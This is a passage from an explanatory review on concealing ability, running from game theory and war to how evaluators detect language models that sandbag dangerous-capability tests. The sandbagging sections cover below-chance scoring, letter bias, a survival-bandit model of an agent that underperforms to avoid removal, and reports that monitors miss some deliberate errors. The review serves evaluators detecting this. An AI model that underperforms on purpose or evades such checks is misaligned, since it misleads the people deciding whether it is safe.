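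He could also reveal part of what he knows. Suppose his early choices lead his opponent to put the probability of state one at either 25% or 75%, each half the time. If he then reveals nothing more, he wins 3/16 per round either way, less than the 1/4 he wins by revealing nothing at all. Aumann and Maschler proved that over a long game, the informed player maximizes his average winnings by choosing the best spread of beliefs that averages to the initial probability. In this game every spread lowers his winnings, so he should reveal nothing.

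In other games, the best choice is to reveal part of what he knows. In this one, his opponent has three options:

| Informed player's choice | State one, left | State one, middle | State one, right | State two, left | State two, middle | State two, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If his opponent knows the state, she chooses middle in state one and left in state two, and he wins nothing. If the states are equally likely and he reveals nothing, she chooses right, where his wins and losses cancel out. He does better if he chooses top or bottom at random once and keeps to that choice for the whole game, with a 75% chance of top in state one and a 25% chance in state two. When his opponent sees top, she thinks state one is 75% likely, so she expects to lose 3 per round on average if she chooses left, and 1 if she chooses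 middle or right. The same holds in reverse when she sees bottom. He therefore wins at least 1 per round on average. So an agent who controls exactly what his actions reveal may still choose to reveal something.

Hiding is less attractive in a short game, and the informed player has no reason to hide in the last round. Suppose the first game is played for only two rounds at even odds. If he uses his knowledge in the first round, he wins 1/2 on average, because his opponent has to guess the state, and then nothing in the second. If he hides at first, he wins 1/4 in the first round and 1/2 in the second. Hiding therefore loses him c = 1/4 in the first round and gains him g = 1/2 in the second, so it is better if the second round is more likely than not to happen.

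### When it pays to look strong

If the rival responds to strength by backing off, g is negative and the agent wants to show his strength. Suppose the rival would lose 4 by attacking a strong agent. If he would also lose 1 from the attack, he wants her to know that he is strong. If he would instead gain 3 by capturing the attackers, he wants to look weak.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how a state in a dispute with another may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight to deter challenges or win concessions. It may conceal either if revealing it would make the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. It may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

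Hiding strength can cause a war that neither side wants. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure that it would win, neither will accept less than $80, so they can't agree. If both knew that each had an even chance, each would expect $30 from fighting, and both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than that. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who suggests that the army's deliberate secrecy may have been the reason.

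A strong state can't solve this problem by announcing its strength, because a weak state could just as easily make the same announcement. A display of strength is convincing only if a weak agent could not produce it or would lose too much by doing so.

Showing ability can also be worthwhile in contests. *Showing Off or Laying Low* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) models a newcomer who can spend resources to reveal his talent to an established rival before they compete. In equilibrium, he does so only if he is exceptionally talented. Both contestants then benefit, because the rival no longer wastes effort on a contest she will probably lose.

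A common model of contests helps explain why only exceptional talent is worth showing. Suppose each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, and both know each other's ability. The rival then puts in effort worth 25% of the prize against an equal, 22% against somebody twice or half as able, and only 8% against somebody ten times or a tenth as able. She tries hardest when the contest is close, so a newcomer gains most if she thinks he is either far better or far worse than she is. If she currently thinks he is her equal, proving that he is twice as able reduces her effort only slightly and may not be worth the trouble. An earlier version of the study by Denter and colleagues found that more talented newcomers may want to imitate less talented ones, or the reverse, depending on how the range of possible talent compares with the rival's talent.

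*Repeated Contests with Commitment* describes a case in which some contestants hide their type by looking stronger. Others always fight as hard as they can, and nobody can tell in advance who they are. In equilibrium, ordinary contestants fight just as hard in the early contests, because this intimidates later rivals. An observer who saw only the early contests would overestimate how hard the ordinary contestants would fight later.

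An agent who doesn't display strength may not be trying to look weak. *Too cool for school* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) shows that when observers have some other, imperfect information about quality, the best agents may rely on it and avoid the effort of signaling, while medium agents signal to distinguish themselves from weak ones. A famous surgeon, for example, may not list her qualifications because her patients already know her reputation. The absence of a display is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than it seems, even if nobody intends to deceive.

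### What an observer can do

An observer can try to deter hiding by making it reduce a strong agent's payoff more, but a small increase may achieve nothing. In the first example, strong agents hide 60% of the time when hiding reduces their payoff by 2. If the reduction rises to 3, they still hide 60% of the time, because that is the rate at which the rival is indifferent between preparing and not preparing. The only change is that she stays unprepared after 83% of weak-looking actions instead of 56%. Once the reduction passes 3.6, hiding is no longer worthwhile and every strong agent shows his strength.

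The rival also benefits all at once. While strong agents hide 60% of the time, she loses 3 on average, counting her preparations, the same as if she ignored the agent's behaviour and always prepared. When they stop hiding, she prepares only for the strong half of agents, and her average loss falls to 1.5.

A lower preparation cost helps her even if agents continue to hide. If preparing costs 2 instead of 3, she will prepare whenever the chance that the agent is strong is above 25%. Strong agents then hide only a third of the time, and her average cost falls to 2.

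An observer can also make it less rewarding to hide ability. A worker who expects a good month to raise next month's target has a reason to slow down, and an employer can remove that reason by fixing the targets in advance. Similarly, contestants gain nothing by losing on purpose if the organiser keeps early results secret from later opponents. The drawback is that the employer can't use what she learns to set a better target, and the later opponents can't use the early results to prepare.

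If the observer can't change the incentives, she should give most weight to the occasions when the agent would lose most by hiding his ability, compared with what he could gain from hiding it later. These include rounds with large prizes and rounds the agent knows are the last. A poor performance in these rounds is better evidence of weakness than one in a practice match. An evaluator who suspects that a language model is underperforming on a test can use the same reasoning if she knows what the model stands to gain or lose.

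The occasion that reveals most about an agent may come too late to help the observer. The Chinese offensive showed US commanders how strong the opposing army was, but only by defeating them. It is therefore safest for an observer to learn when the agent has a lot at stake and she has little. If she is the agent's rival, she can sometimes arrange this by offering a large prize in a contest she can lose without much harm.

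## How can an evaluator tell deliberate underperformance from inability?

Before releasing a language model, developers and government institutes test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or breaking into computers. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks these capabilities. A model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining has an incentive to underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging would make a dangerous model look safe.

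*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that evaluators have to measure sandbagging against the model's capability, which they may not know. An evaluator who sees a score of 40% can't tell whether the model could have scored 90%.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to tell from inability when the evaluator has no answer key. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back effort on safety work, such as searching code for security flaws. If a model reports three flaws in a program, a reviewer may not know whether there was a fourth. Most of the methods below need questions with known answers.

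In nearly all the experiments below, researchers told or trained the models to underperform, so they knew the underperformance was deliberate. Someone evaluating a new model would not know whether its poor performance was deliberate.

### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists have the same problem with people who may be feigning memory loss. A typical test shows a series of pictures, then presents pairs and asks which picture in each pair the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and gets about half right, while someone who remembers the pictures and deliberately picks the wrong ones may get far fewer.

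Suppose a respondent gets 35 out of 100 such questions right. The probability of a score this low under pure guessing is

P(35 or fewer) = Σ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0018

where the sum runs from i = 0 to 35 and C(100, i) is the number of ways to get exactly i questions right. Only about 0.2% of guessers would score this low, so the respondent probably knows the answers he is avoiding.

The probability that a low scorer is feigning depends on how common feigning is. Suppose 10% of respondents feign, one in five of them scores 35 or lower, and the other 90% of respondents guess. A score of 35 or lower then raises the probability of feigning from 10% to 93%, but a higher score lowers it only to 8%. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who feign, so clinicians combine several tests.

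Tests of language models often have more than two options per question, so guessing gives a lower score and leaves less room to score below it. With ten options, a guesser gets about 10 out of 100 questions right, and a score has to be 2 or lower to be as unlikely as 35 or lower was with two options.

A preference for one letter can also push a score below the usual chance level. If a respondent's choices have nothing to do with the right answers, the expected score is

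Σ p_c · q_c

where p_c is the share of questions whose right answer is option c, and q_c is how often the respondent picks c. This can't be lower than the smallest p_c. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, therefore use the smallest p_c as the floor. In their four-option test, D was right on 23.7% of questions, so a model that always answered D would score 23.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

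A score clearly below chance shows that the answers depend in some way on the correct ones, but the respondent might still not know which answers are correct. A student who believes that heavy objects always fall faster will consistently choose the wrong answer to some physics questions without trying to deceive anyone. Such misconceptions can lower exam scores, but they are unlikely to affect a memory test with pictures.

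### Small models that were told to underperform

Cacioli tested whether language models score below chance when told to do badly. He gave three small models from 2024 a set of 2,000 exam questions with ten options each, 500 in each of four subjects. In one condition he told them to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. With four conditions, the experiment had 24,000 trials. The results for economics were typical:

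| Model | Answering normally (%) | Told to underperform (%) | Told to pick the least likely answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 54.8 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2 | 51.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2 | 30.0 | 24.7 |

No model told to underperform scored below the 10% chance level in any of the four subjects. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama in law.

When told to underperform, Qwen and Phi gave the same answers as before on 61% to 89% of questions. When told to pick the least likely option, they scored well below chance in most subjects, which shows that they could avoid right answers. They apparently didn't interpret "underperform" as an instruction to do so.

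Llama changed its answers mainly by shifting towards certain letters. It chose E on 31.8% of questions and F on 26.1%, regardless of the question. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, it scored 32.7 percentage points higher than when answering normally.

The questions always listed their options in the same order, so E and F might have contained the most tempting wrong answers. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this by rotating the options of the same 2,000 questions, again in 24,000 trials with the same models. Llama's preference was stronger this time and barely changed when the options moved. It chose E on 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation. After rotation, Llama got 72.1% of questions right when the correct option was E and only 4.3% when the correct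 option was A.

The evidence that Llama was following position is less clear for individual questions. Cacioli's criterion, set in advance, required Llama to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. On another 19.7%, it chose the same option in its new position. The content of the options therefore still influenced Llama's choices, even though its overall preference for certain letters hardly changed.

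These results greatly limit what an evaluator can conclude from a score above chance. A test for below-chance scores would have missed Llama, the only one of the three models that clearly complied. An unbalanced answer key could also cause a false alarm. If A had been the right answer to every question, Llama's score of 4.3% would have suggested that it was avoiding right answers, when it was mostly choosing other letters. The floor from Gan and colleagues is zero for such a key, which prevents this mistake.

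Counting how often Llama chose each answer letter would have exposed it more easily. Cacioli measured how evenly Llama spread its answers across the letters, using entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means perfectly even. The score fell from 0.97 under normal instructions to 0.68 when Llama was underperforming. But only one model showed this pattern clearly, and Cacioli warns that other unusual instructions might produce it in a model that isn't sandbagging. Phi favored J in the first study, but J was not its most common choice in the second.

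More capable models may avoid the right answers themselves. Gan and colleagues asked two much stronger models to get a given percentage of 250 four-option questions right:

| Requested score | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | not tested |

A score of 1.2% means 3 right answers out of 250, which is practically impossible for a model whose choices are unrelated to the right answers. The models saw each question separately, so they couldn't keep track of their score. This may explain the sudden drop, since a model that makes the same decision each time about whether to answer correctly will get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Checking for below-chance scores would have exposed the most extreme underperformance here, but Claude's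 22.4% is too close to the floor of 23.7% to prove that it underperformed deliberately.

### Scores over time

The timing of an agent's high and low scores may also reveal sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) models an agent that takes T tests in a row. In each test it chooses one of several actions and receives a score for how dangerous the result is. The agent aims for high scores because its goal is to do the dangerous things that the tests measure. If its total score reaches a threshold h*, the evaluator removes it and it loses everything it has earned. Otherwise the evaluator releases it, and it can act freely for another T′ steps.

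Let μ₁ be the average score of the most dangerous action. The value of the best policy at any point in the tests is

V = expected earnings in the remaining tests + P(survival) × T′ × μ₁

The agent can find this policy by backward induction from the last test.

When its total h is close to the threshold, the agent will choose the safest action if

β · (h + T′ · μ₁) ≥ ε

Here β is the smallest amount by which the safest action raises the chance of survival compared with any other action, and ε is the most the agent could gain during the tests by choosing differently. The agent deliberately underperforms because it would lose both its past earnings and its future freedom if it were removed.

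Suppose the threshold is 200, the agent has 150 points, and one test is left. A safe action scores 0. A risky action has a 90% chance of scoring 20 and a 10% chance of scoring 90, which would put the agent over the threshold. The evaluator would then remove it, and it would forfeit its points. The 90% chance of scoring 20 gives an expected gain of 18 points. If the agent expects 100 free steps worth 78.4 points each after the test, the 10% risk of removal gives an expected loss of 0.1 × (150 + 7,840) = 799 points, so it chooses the safe action. Without free steps, the expected loss would be only 15 points, and it would choose the risky action.

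In the simulations, agents took 50 tests scored from 0 to 90 and chose among five actions with average scores from 2.4 to 78.4. With a threshold of 1,000, the optimal agent chose the most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests, then mixed in weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it started mixing in weaker actions sooner and relied more on the weakest.

An incapable agent would score low from the start. Dyer and colleagues assume that it always takes the weakest action, and they compare the two explanations with a likelihood ratio:

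P(scores | incapable) / P(scores | sandbagging)

For each test, the evaluator works out which action an optimal sandbagger with the same total would have chosen. The evaluator then divides the probability of the observed score under the weakest action by its probability under the sandbagger's action, and multiplies the ratios from all the tests. If the product exceeds a chosen cutoff, the evaluator concludes that the agent is incapable.

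Suppose an incapable agent always takes the weakest action, which scores 0 in 90% of tests, while the most dangerous action scores 0 in only 1%. If a sandbagger would start with the most dangerous action, a score of 0 on the first test favours "incapable" by 90 to 1. Once a sandbagger would have switched to the weakest action, both kinds of agent have the same score probabilities, so further tests can't distinguish them.

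The evaluator can clear a sandbagger or accuse an incapable agent, and a higher cutoff makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 score sequences for each kind of agent and plotted how the error rates change with the cutoff. With a threshold of 500, which allows five of the most dangerous responses, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly for every T′ they tried. With thresholds of 200 and 100, the test got worse as T′ increased.

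With a threshold of 100, which allows only one such response, the test became almost useless. The paper is inconsistent about this, because it also describes the test as working reasonably well at T′ = 100. At this threshold, the evaluator would also often remove an incapable agent that scores 2.4 per test, because its total after 50 tests would average 120.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it will have after release. An agent that underestimates both has less reason to hold back, so its early scores will show more of its ability.

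So far the evidence comes only from simulated agents that follow the model exactly. The evaluator would have to know the score for each action, what the agent wants and how strict the agent thinks the test is. The comparison also allows for only two types of agent, and an honest agent of medium ability fits neither. Its steady medium scores could count as evidence of sandbagging simply because an agent that always takes the weakest action would almost never produce them.

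*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns more generally that a capable model may imitate real incompetence closely enough to evade detectors that use only scores.

### Incentives to do well or badly

An evaluator can instead try to bring out the hidden ability. In the box-lifting task from the first section, a larger reward revealed a contestant's strength. Offering a language model a reward in words may not have the same effect. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), telling models that their performance on a goal mattered hardly changed their behaviour in four tasks, because the statement did not change what their actions earned.

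Wording can still affect results. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that praising caution made the model GPT-OSS-20B slightly more accurate when it reasoned at length, and reduced its confident wrong answers, while praising competence increased them. Neither study tested sandbagging models, so they show only that an evaluator can't rely on a verbal incentive to bring out a model's full ability.

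*Propensities Please* attaches a penalty to success instead. In one condition, the model sees only the task. In the other, it also reads that it has already answered 10 questions correctly, that any model with more than 10 correct answers will have its ability to sabotage removed, and that it must score low to stay in use. If the model does worse in the second condition, the stated consequences are probably the reason.

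A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if another language model reads the full record, including the reasoning, and classifies the error as deliberate. This method can separate deliberate errors from ordinary ones only if the reasoning is honest. According to Cacioli, a 2025 study found that frontier models could sandbag undetected by such readers 16% to 36% of the time.

### Training and changes inside the model

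An evaluator with access to the model itself can also train it or change its internal calculations. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on four open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. Its own method works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in the text to another.

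The researchers gave each model the same 400 exam questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions to answer incorrectly. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the model answered, and counted two heads as linked if their outputs were strongly correlated across questions. They then grouped the heads by how they behaved when the model was told to answer correctly, and counted the links within each group.

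The models had fewer links within groups when they were underperforming. The drop was between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points across all four models and all four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest instruction changed the figure by at most 0.24 points, and instructions to answer at random or to refuse, tested on two of the models, had similarly small effects. The drop therefore doesn't seem to come from unusual instructions in general.

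Next, the researchers switched off a small share of heads, the ones that had lost the most links. On 13,228 exam questions, this raised the score of an underperforming Mistral-24B by 12 to 18 points, depending on how they measured the links. Switching off random heads in the same layers lowered the score by 0.8 points. In a separate comparison, Mistral gained about 29 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Across all four models, switching off the chosen heads lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points.

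The full method goes further and uses four solved questions to train small adjustments to the chosen heads. The table compares it with other ways of recovering ability on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects. All the models had instructions to underperform:

| Method | Mistral-24B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | GPT-OSS-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 27.3 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
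| Start the model's reply with a promise of the correct answer | 30.8 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| Show five solved questions | 15.6 | 73.0 | 20.0 | 51.3 |
| Add random noise throughout the model | 33.0 | 56.5 | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| Train a small add-on with four solved questions | 64.9 | 57.1 | 74.5 | 60.1 |
| Adjust the chosen heads with four solved questions | 71.4 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 63.7 |

Without any intervention, Llama-3.3-70B scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and only 6.5% on a school science exam. So a larger Llama than the one Cacioli tested does avoid right answers, at least when told to give wrong ones.

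Mistral's score on the science exam rose from 16.5% to 89.9% after the researchers adjusted its heads using four questions from a different exam. Four questions are too few for this training to have taught Mistral much, so it must already have had most of the knowledge needed for the higher score.

Access to the model's internals helped most with Mistral and Llama, where changing only the input recovered little. Showing Qwen five solved questions worked better than any method that changed the model. The same five questions lowered Mistral's score, so an evaluator who tried only this method would have become more confident that Mistral was weak. Since different methods work on different models, the evaluator should try several and treat the best result as a lower bound on ability.

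Results can also vary from run to run. When the researchers repeated the add-on training five times on Llama, its science exam scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard deviation was only 4 points when they adjusted the chosen heads, so a single failed attempt at adjusting heads is better evidence of the model's ability than a single failed attempt at add-on training.

To choose the heads, the researchers needed to see the model answer both honestly and dishonestly. This is a serious limitation because an evaluator who could make a suspected model answer honestly would already know its ability. The researchers partly addressed this with password-locked models, which another team had trained to answer well only if the prompt contained a secret password. To get a substitute for honest behaviour without using the password, they started the model's reply with a promise of the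 correct answer, which recovers some of the ability by itself.

One password-locked version of Mistral scored 51.6% after the researchers adjusted the chosen heads, 21.5% after they trained an add-on, and 15.5% after they added noise. Starting the reply with a promise gave 50.3%, so access to the internals added little here. On a version with extra training to resist recovery, adjusting the heads gave 39.2% and the promise gave only 25.4%, so the internal method was more useful on the model whose ability was harder to reach.

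A large gain after such an intervention is strong evidence of hidden ability, particularly if the same intervention doesn't improve honest models. If there is no gain, the model may be incapable or the method may have failed. None of the models in this study had decided to underperform on its own, and a model that did might work differently internally.

### Making a model believably weaker

Gan and colleagues tried to lower a model's score and checked whether it then failed like a model that really is weaker. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. By varying how strongly this training affected the model, they could set its score on multiple-choice questions to 80% or 60% of the original level, with an average error of 1.9 percentage points.

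The score was convincing, but the pattern of right and wrong answers was not. Gan and colleagues had rated the difficulty of the questions from the answers of six Qwen models, including the original model and the smaller one. They then compared the weakened model with the smaller one at about the same overall score:

| Model | All questions (%) | Easiest third (%) | Middle third (%) | Hardest third (%) |
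|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7 | 98.2 | 94.9 | 62.1 |
| Weakened model | 75.3 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 41.4 |
| Smaller model | 73.4 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 15.2 |

The weakened model missed more easy questions than the smaller one but was 2.7 times as likely to get a hard question right, so a right answer to a hard question is evidence that a model is weakened rather than smaller. If the answers are independent, a score of four out of ten on hard questions is about 6 times as likely from the weakened model as from the smaller one. An evaluator can therefore learn more from which questions a model gets right than from its total score.

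Like Cacioli's Llama, the weakened model also favoured one letter. At the score in the table, it chose its most common letter 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller model. When Gan and colleagues lowered the score much further, it answered D on up to 97% of the questions that the original model got right. Two Llama models trained in the same way favoured A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the weakened Qwen still mostly chose D, so it was choosing by letter rather than by content.

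Two people sorted the errors in 740 model answers by type, such as a calculation mistake or a misunderstanding of the question. On the multiple-choice questions, the weakened model and the smaller one made almost the same mix of errors. The difference between them appeared only when the researchers counted the letters chosen across many answers.

This evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters and one training run per setting. The evaluator also needs a truly weaker model for comparison, preferably from the same family, because a different kind of model might find different questions hard.

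The weakened model was more believable when it had to call software tools, where answers are structured commands and it had no answer letter to favour. It reached the requested scores less precisely, with an average error of 7 points, but its mistakes closely matched those of the smaller model, and it lost accuracy on the same kinds of questions. Gan and colleagues could confirm this only for Qwen, because the small Llama model they used for comparison could hardly use tools. When the mistakes match this closely, an evaluator cannot tell from the score or the pattern of errors whether the model lacks the ability, so trying to recover the ability is the better test.

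## How well do people and language models judge an opponent's ability?

Some evaluators can check an agent's actions against an answer key or a chess program, but most observers see only a few actions and must rely on their own judgment.

### A mouse in a maze

In *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues showed people short animations of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze and asked them to rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. The mouse knows the layout of the maze, but the treat is equally likely to be in any square it hasn't seen. An intelligent mouse should therefore consider how far away each room is and how many unseen squares it contains.

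For example, a mouse might stand between a small room with 2 hidden squares, 2 steps to the left, and a large room with 6 hidden squares, 3 steps to the right. The treat is equally likely to be in any of these squares, and the mouse can see a whole room once it arrives. If it goes left first, it finds the treat after 2 steps a quarter of the time and after 7 steps otherwise, for an average of 5.75 steps. If it goes right first, the average is 4.25. Going right is therefore the better choice, even though a mouse that goes left may get lucky and find the treat in 2 steps, and one that goes right may need 8.

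In the model, the value of a move a is

Q(a) = Σ P(s) · V(s, a) + γ · max Q(a′)

Here P(s) is the mouse's belief that the treat is in square s, and V(s, a) is larger the closer the move brings the mouse to that square. The last term is the value of the best next move, reduced by a factor γ because it comes later. The mouse picks moves with some random noise, using the same kind of choice rule as in the earlier sections. It may also forget which squares it has checked, or know in advance where the treat is. Kryven and colleagues used advance knowledge to produce mice that looked lucky.

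The model of the observer works backwards from the mouse's path to the combination of noise, forgetting and advance knowledge that best explains it, a method called inverse planning. It then ranks the mouse by how well a search with that combination performs across many random mazes.

Twelve people rated 30 of these animations in a laboratory. They rated efficient mice almost the same whether the mouse found the treat early (4.7) or late (4.6). The model's ranking explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 32% for a simpler account based on how many moves the mouse made and how often it returned to the same square.

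An online experiment with 30 people gave a more mixed picture. A statistical analysis put 19 of them in a group that judged the quality of the mouse's planning. The paper gives the size of the group that judged by outcome as 8, which leaves three people unaccounted for. Two raters who read the participants' explanations also counted 19 and 8, and disagreed about the other three. Half of the animations stopped before the mouse found the treat, so these observers had only its choices to judge:

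| What the mouse did | Average rating from people who judged planning | Average rating from people who judged outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Searched efficiently, found the treat early | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Searched efficiently, found the treat late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Had advance knowledge of where the treat was | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Made a good choice, then the animation stopped | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Made a poor choice, then the animation stopped | 3.3 | 3.3 |
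| Searched forgetfully and inefficiently | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Judging by outcome is reasonable for an observer who can't tell which choice was better. Suppose good planners go to the large room first 90% of the time and poor planners 50% of the time. If a mouse goes to the large room first, an observer who understands the maze gets a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of good planning. Whether the mouse then finds the treat there adds no evidence, because once the choice is known, the result depends only on luck. An observer who doesn't understand the maze can still see whether the treat was in the first room the mouse tried. Good planners find it there 70% of the time and poor planners 50% of the time, so seeing a mouse do so gives a ratio of 1.4.

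Later work supports this explanation. In three experiments in *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021), people used both the plan and the outcome, and they still judged the plan when they couldn't see the outcome. The weight they gave each was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection. Kryven's doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, which is based on five experiments, also measured how well people planned. Most could plan between one and five decisions ahead, and the less skilled planners were more likely to judge by outcome. People can test their own planning in a version of the task described in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, in which they walk through the maze and try to reach a hidden exit in as few steps as possible.

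These are correlations, so they don't prove that poor planning causes people to rely on outcomes. But they suggest that people, like the checkers program that couldn't recognise a teammate that searched deeper, can only judge a plan if they are able to work out a good one themselves.

Kryven and colleagues suggest that some people who judged by outcome may also have credited the mouse with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. If a mouse can smell the treat, finding it quickly is evidence of capability, and a choice of room that looks poor may not be.

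People also judge an agent's intelligence by how it reaches its answers. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports studies in which people read descriptions of fast and slow thinkers. They rated the slow thinkers as more intelligent, even when both kinds were right 95% of the time. AI models given the same descriptions showed almost the same preference. An agent could therefore seem more intelligent to such observers just by taking longer to answer. But if two people are equally accurate on the same problems, the faster one is probably more capable.

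### Expectations of AI opponents

Someone facing an AI usually knows it is one, and may have an opinion of its ability before it acts. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied such opinions with 72 students in April 2024. The students played the guessing game in groups of three, where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each student played first against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They received no feedback until the end, so they couldn't learn from how the models played.

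Students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the models. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, 6 said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Another 4 expected the models to cooperate by guessing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

Both expectations were wrong. When the researchers had the two models play the game, both guessed 50, which is the average guess of players who choose at random. But the students lost nothing by overestimating the models. If two players guess 50 and the third guesses 0, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other guess below 50 would also have won. A student who guessed 0 because she thought the models were perfect reasoners would have won the prize and had no reason to change her mind.

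The evidence for the lower average is weaker than it looks. Students always played the models after playing one another, so they may have guessed lower because they had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the game against students was the first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and could be due to chance. The rise in guesses of 0, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is somewhat less affected, but it also falls just short of statistical significance.

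Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that strong reasoners were especially likely to guess 0 against the models. This finding is uncertain because they give the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

A wrong expectation about a player can persist despite evidence against it. Suppose strong players guess 50 in 10% of games and weak players in 60%, so a guess of 50 favours "weak" by 6 to 1. An observer who initially gives the player a 50% chance of being strong should lower that estimate to 14% after seeing the guess. If the label "AI" has raised the initial estimate to 80%, the same guess lowers it only to 40%. In the first section's example, the observer should attack at 14% but stay on guard at 40%. Kasparov may have made a similar mistake when he took Deep Blue's random move for a deep plan.

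### Repeated play with a chatbot

People who play an AI repeatedly can learn from its actions, but their results then reflect both the AI label and what they have learned. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Some could chat with it before every round and others only before the first round of each game. The comparison group was 108 people who had played one another in a 2024 study by Dvorak and Fehrler.

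Two versions of *Playing Against the Machine* give different results for how the AI compares with human partners. In one, people at first cooperated with the AI about as much as people in the earlier study had cooperated with one another. Cooperation between people then became nearly complete, while cooperation with the AI levelled off. In the other, people who could chat before every round cooperated 83.2% of the time with the AI and 69.0% of the time with other people. So the study doesn't settle whether people trust an AI partner more or less than a human one.

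The effect of chatting is clearer. People cooperated with the AI 45.3% of the time when they couldn't chat with it and 81.2% when they could chat once before the game. They knew that their partner was an AI in both cases, so knowing this can't explain the difference. The conversation changed what they expected from the AI or how they wanted to treat it. After the chat, they tended to use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner first defects, which suggests that they were willing to cooperate but stayed alert.

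None of this shows how capable people thought GPT-5.2 was. A person may cooperate because she thinks the AI is clever enough to see the value of cooperation, or because she thinks it is programmed to be nice. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the actions, researchers could show two groups the same moves, tell one group that a person made them and the other that an AI did, and ask both to rate the player's ability.

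### Language models that are told who they face

Language models also change their play according to the label on an opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2025. Each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". The table shows the median guesses of some of them:

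| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as "self-aware" and concluded that they rank themselves above other AI models, and other AI models above humans. To qualify, a model had to guess lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher against "AI models like you" than against other AI models. A model could therefore qualify without distinguishing itself from other AI models, and 13 of the 21 had the same median guess against both. A model that had merely learned from its training text that computers are more logical than people would pass this test.

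The test depends little on self-knowledge. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly distinguished between humans and AI models, but Kim classified it as not self-aware because its guess was half a point higher against models like itself.

There is some evidence of a smaller effect. In 20 of the 21 models, the average guess was lower when the opponents were "like you", although the difference in medians was only about 1 point. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models compared their own ability with that of others. If all the players are alike, they will probably guess the same number, and a model that notices this may find it easier to reason its way to 0. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

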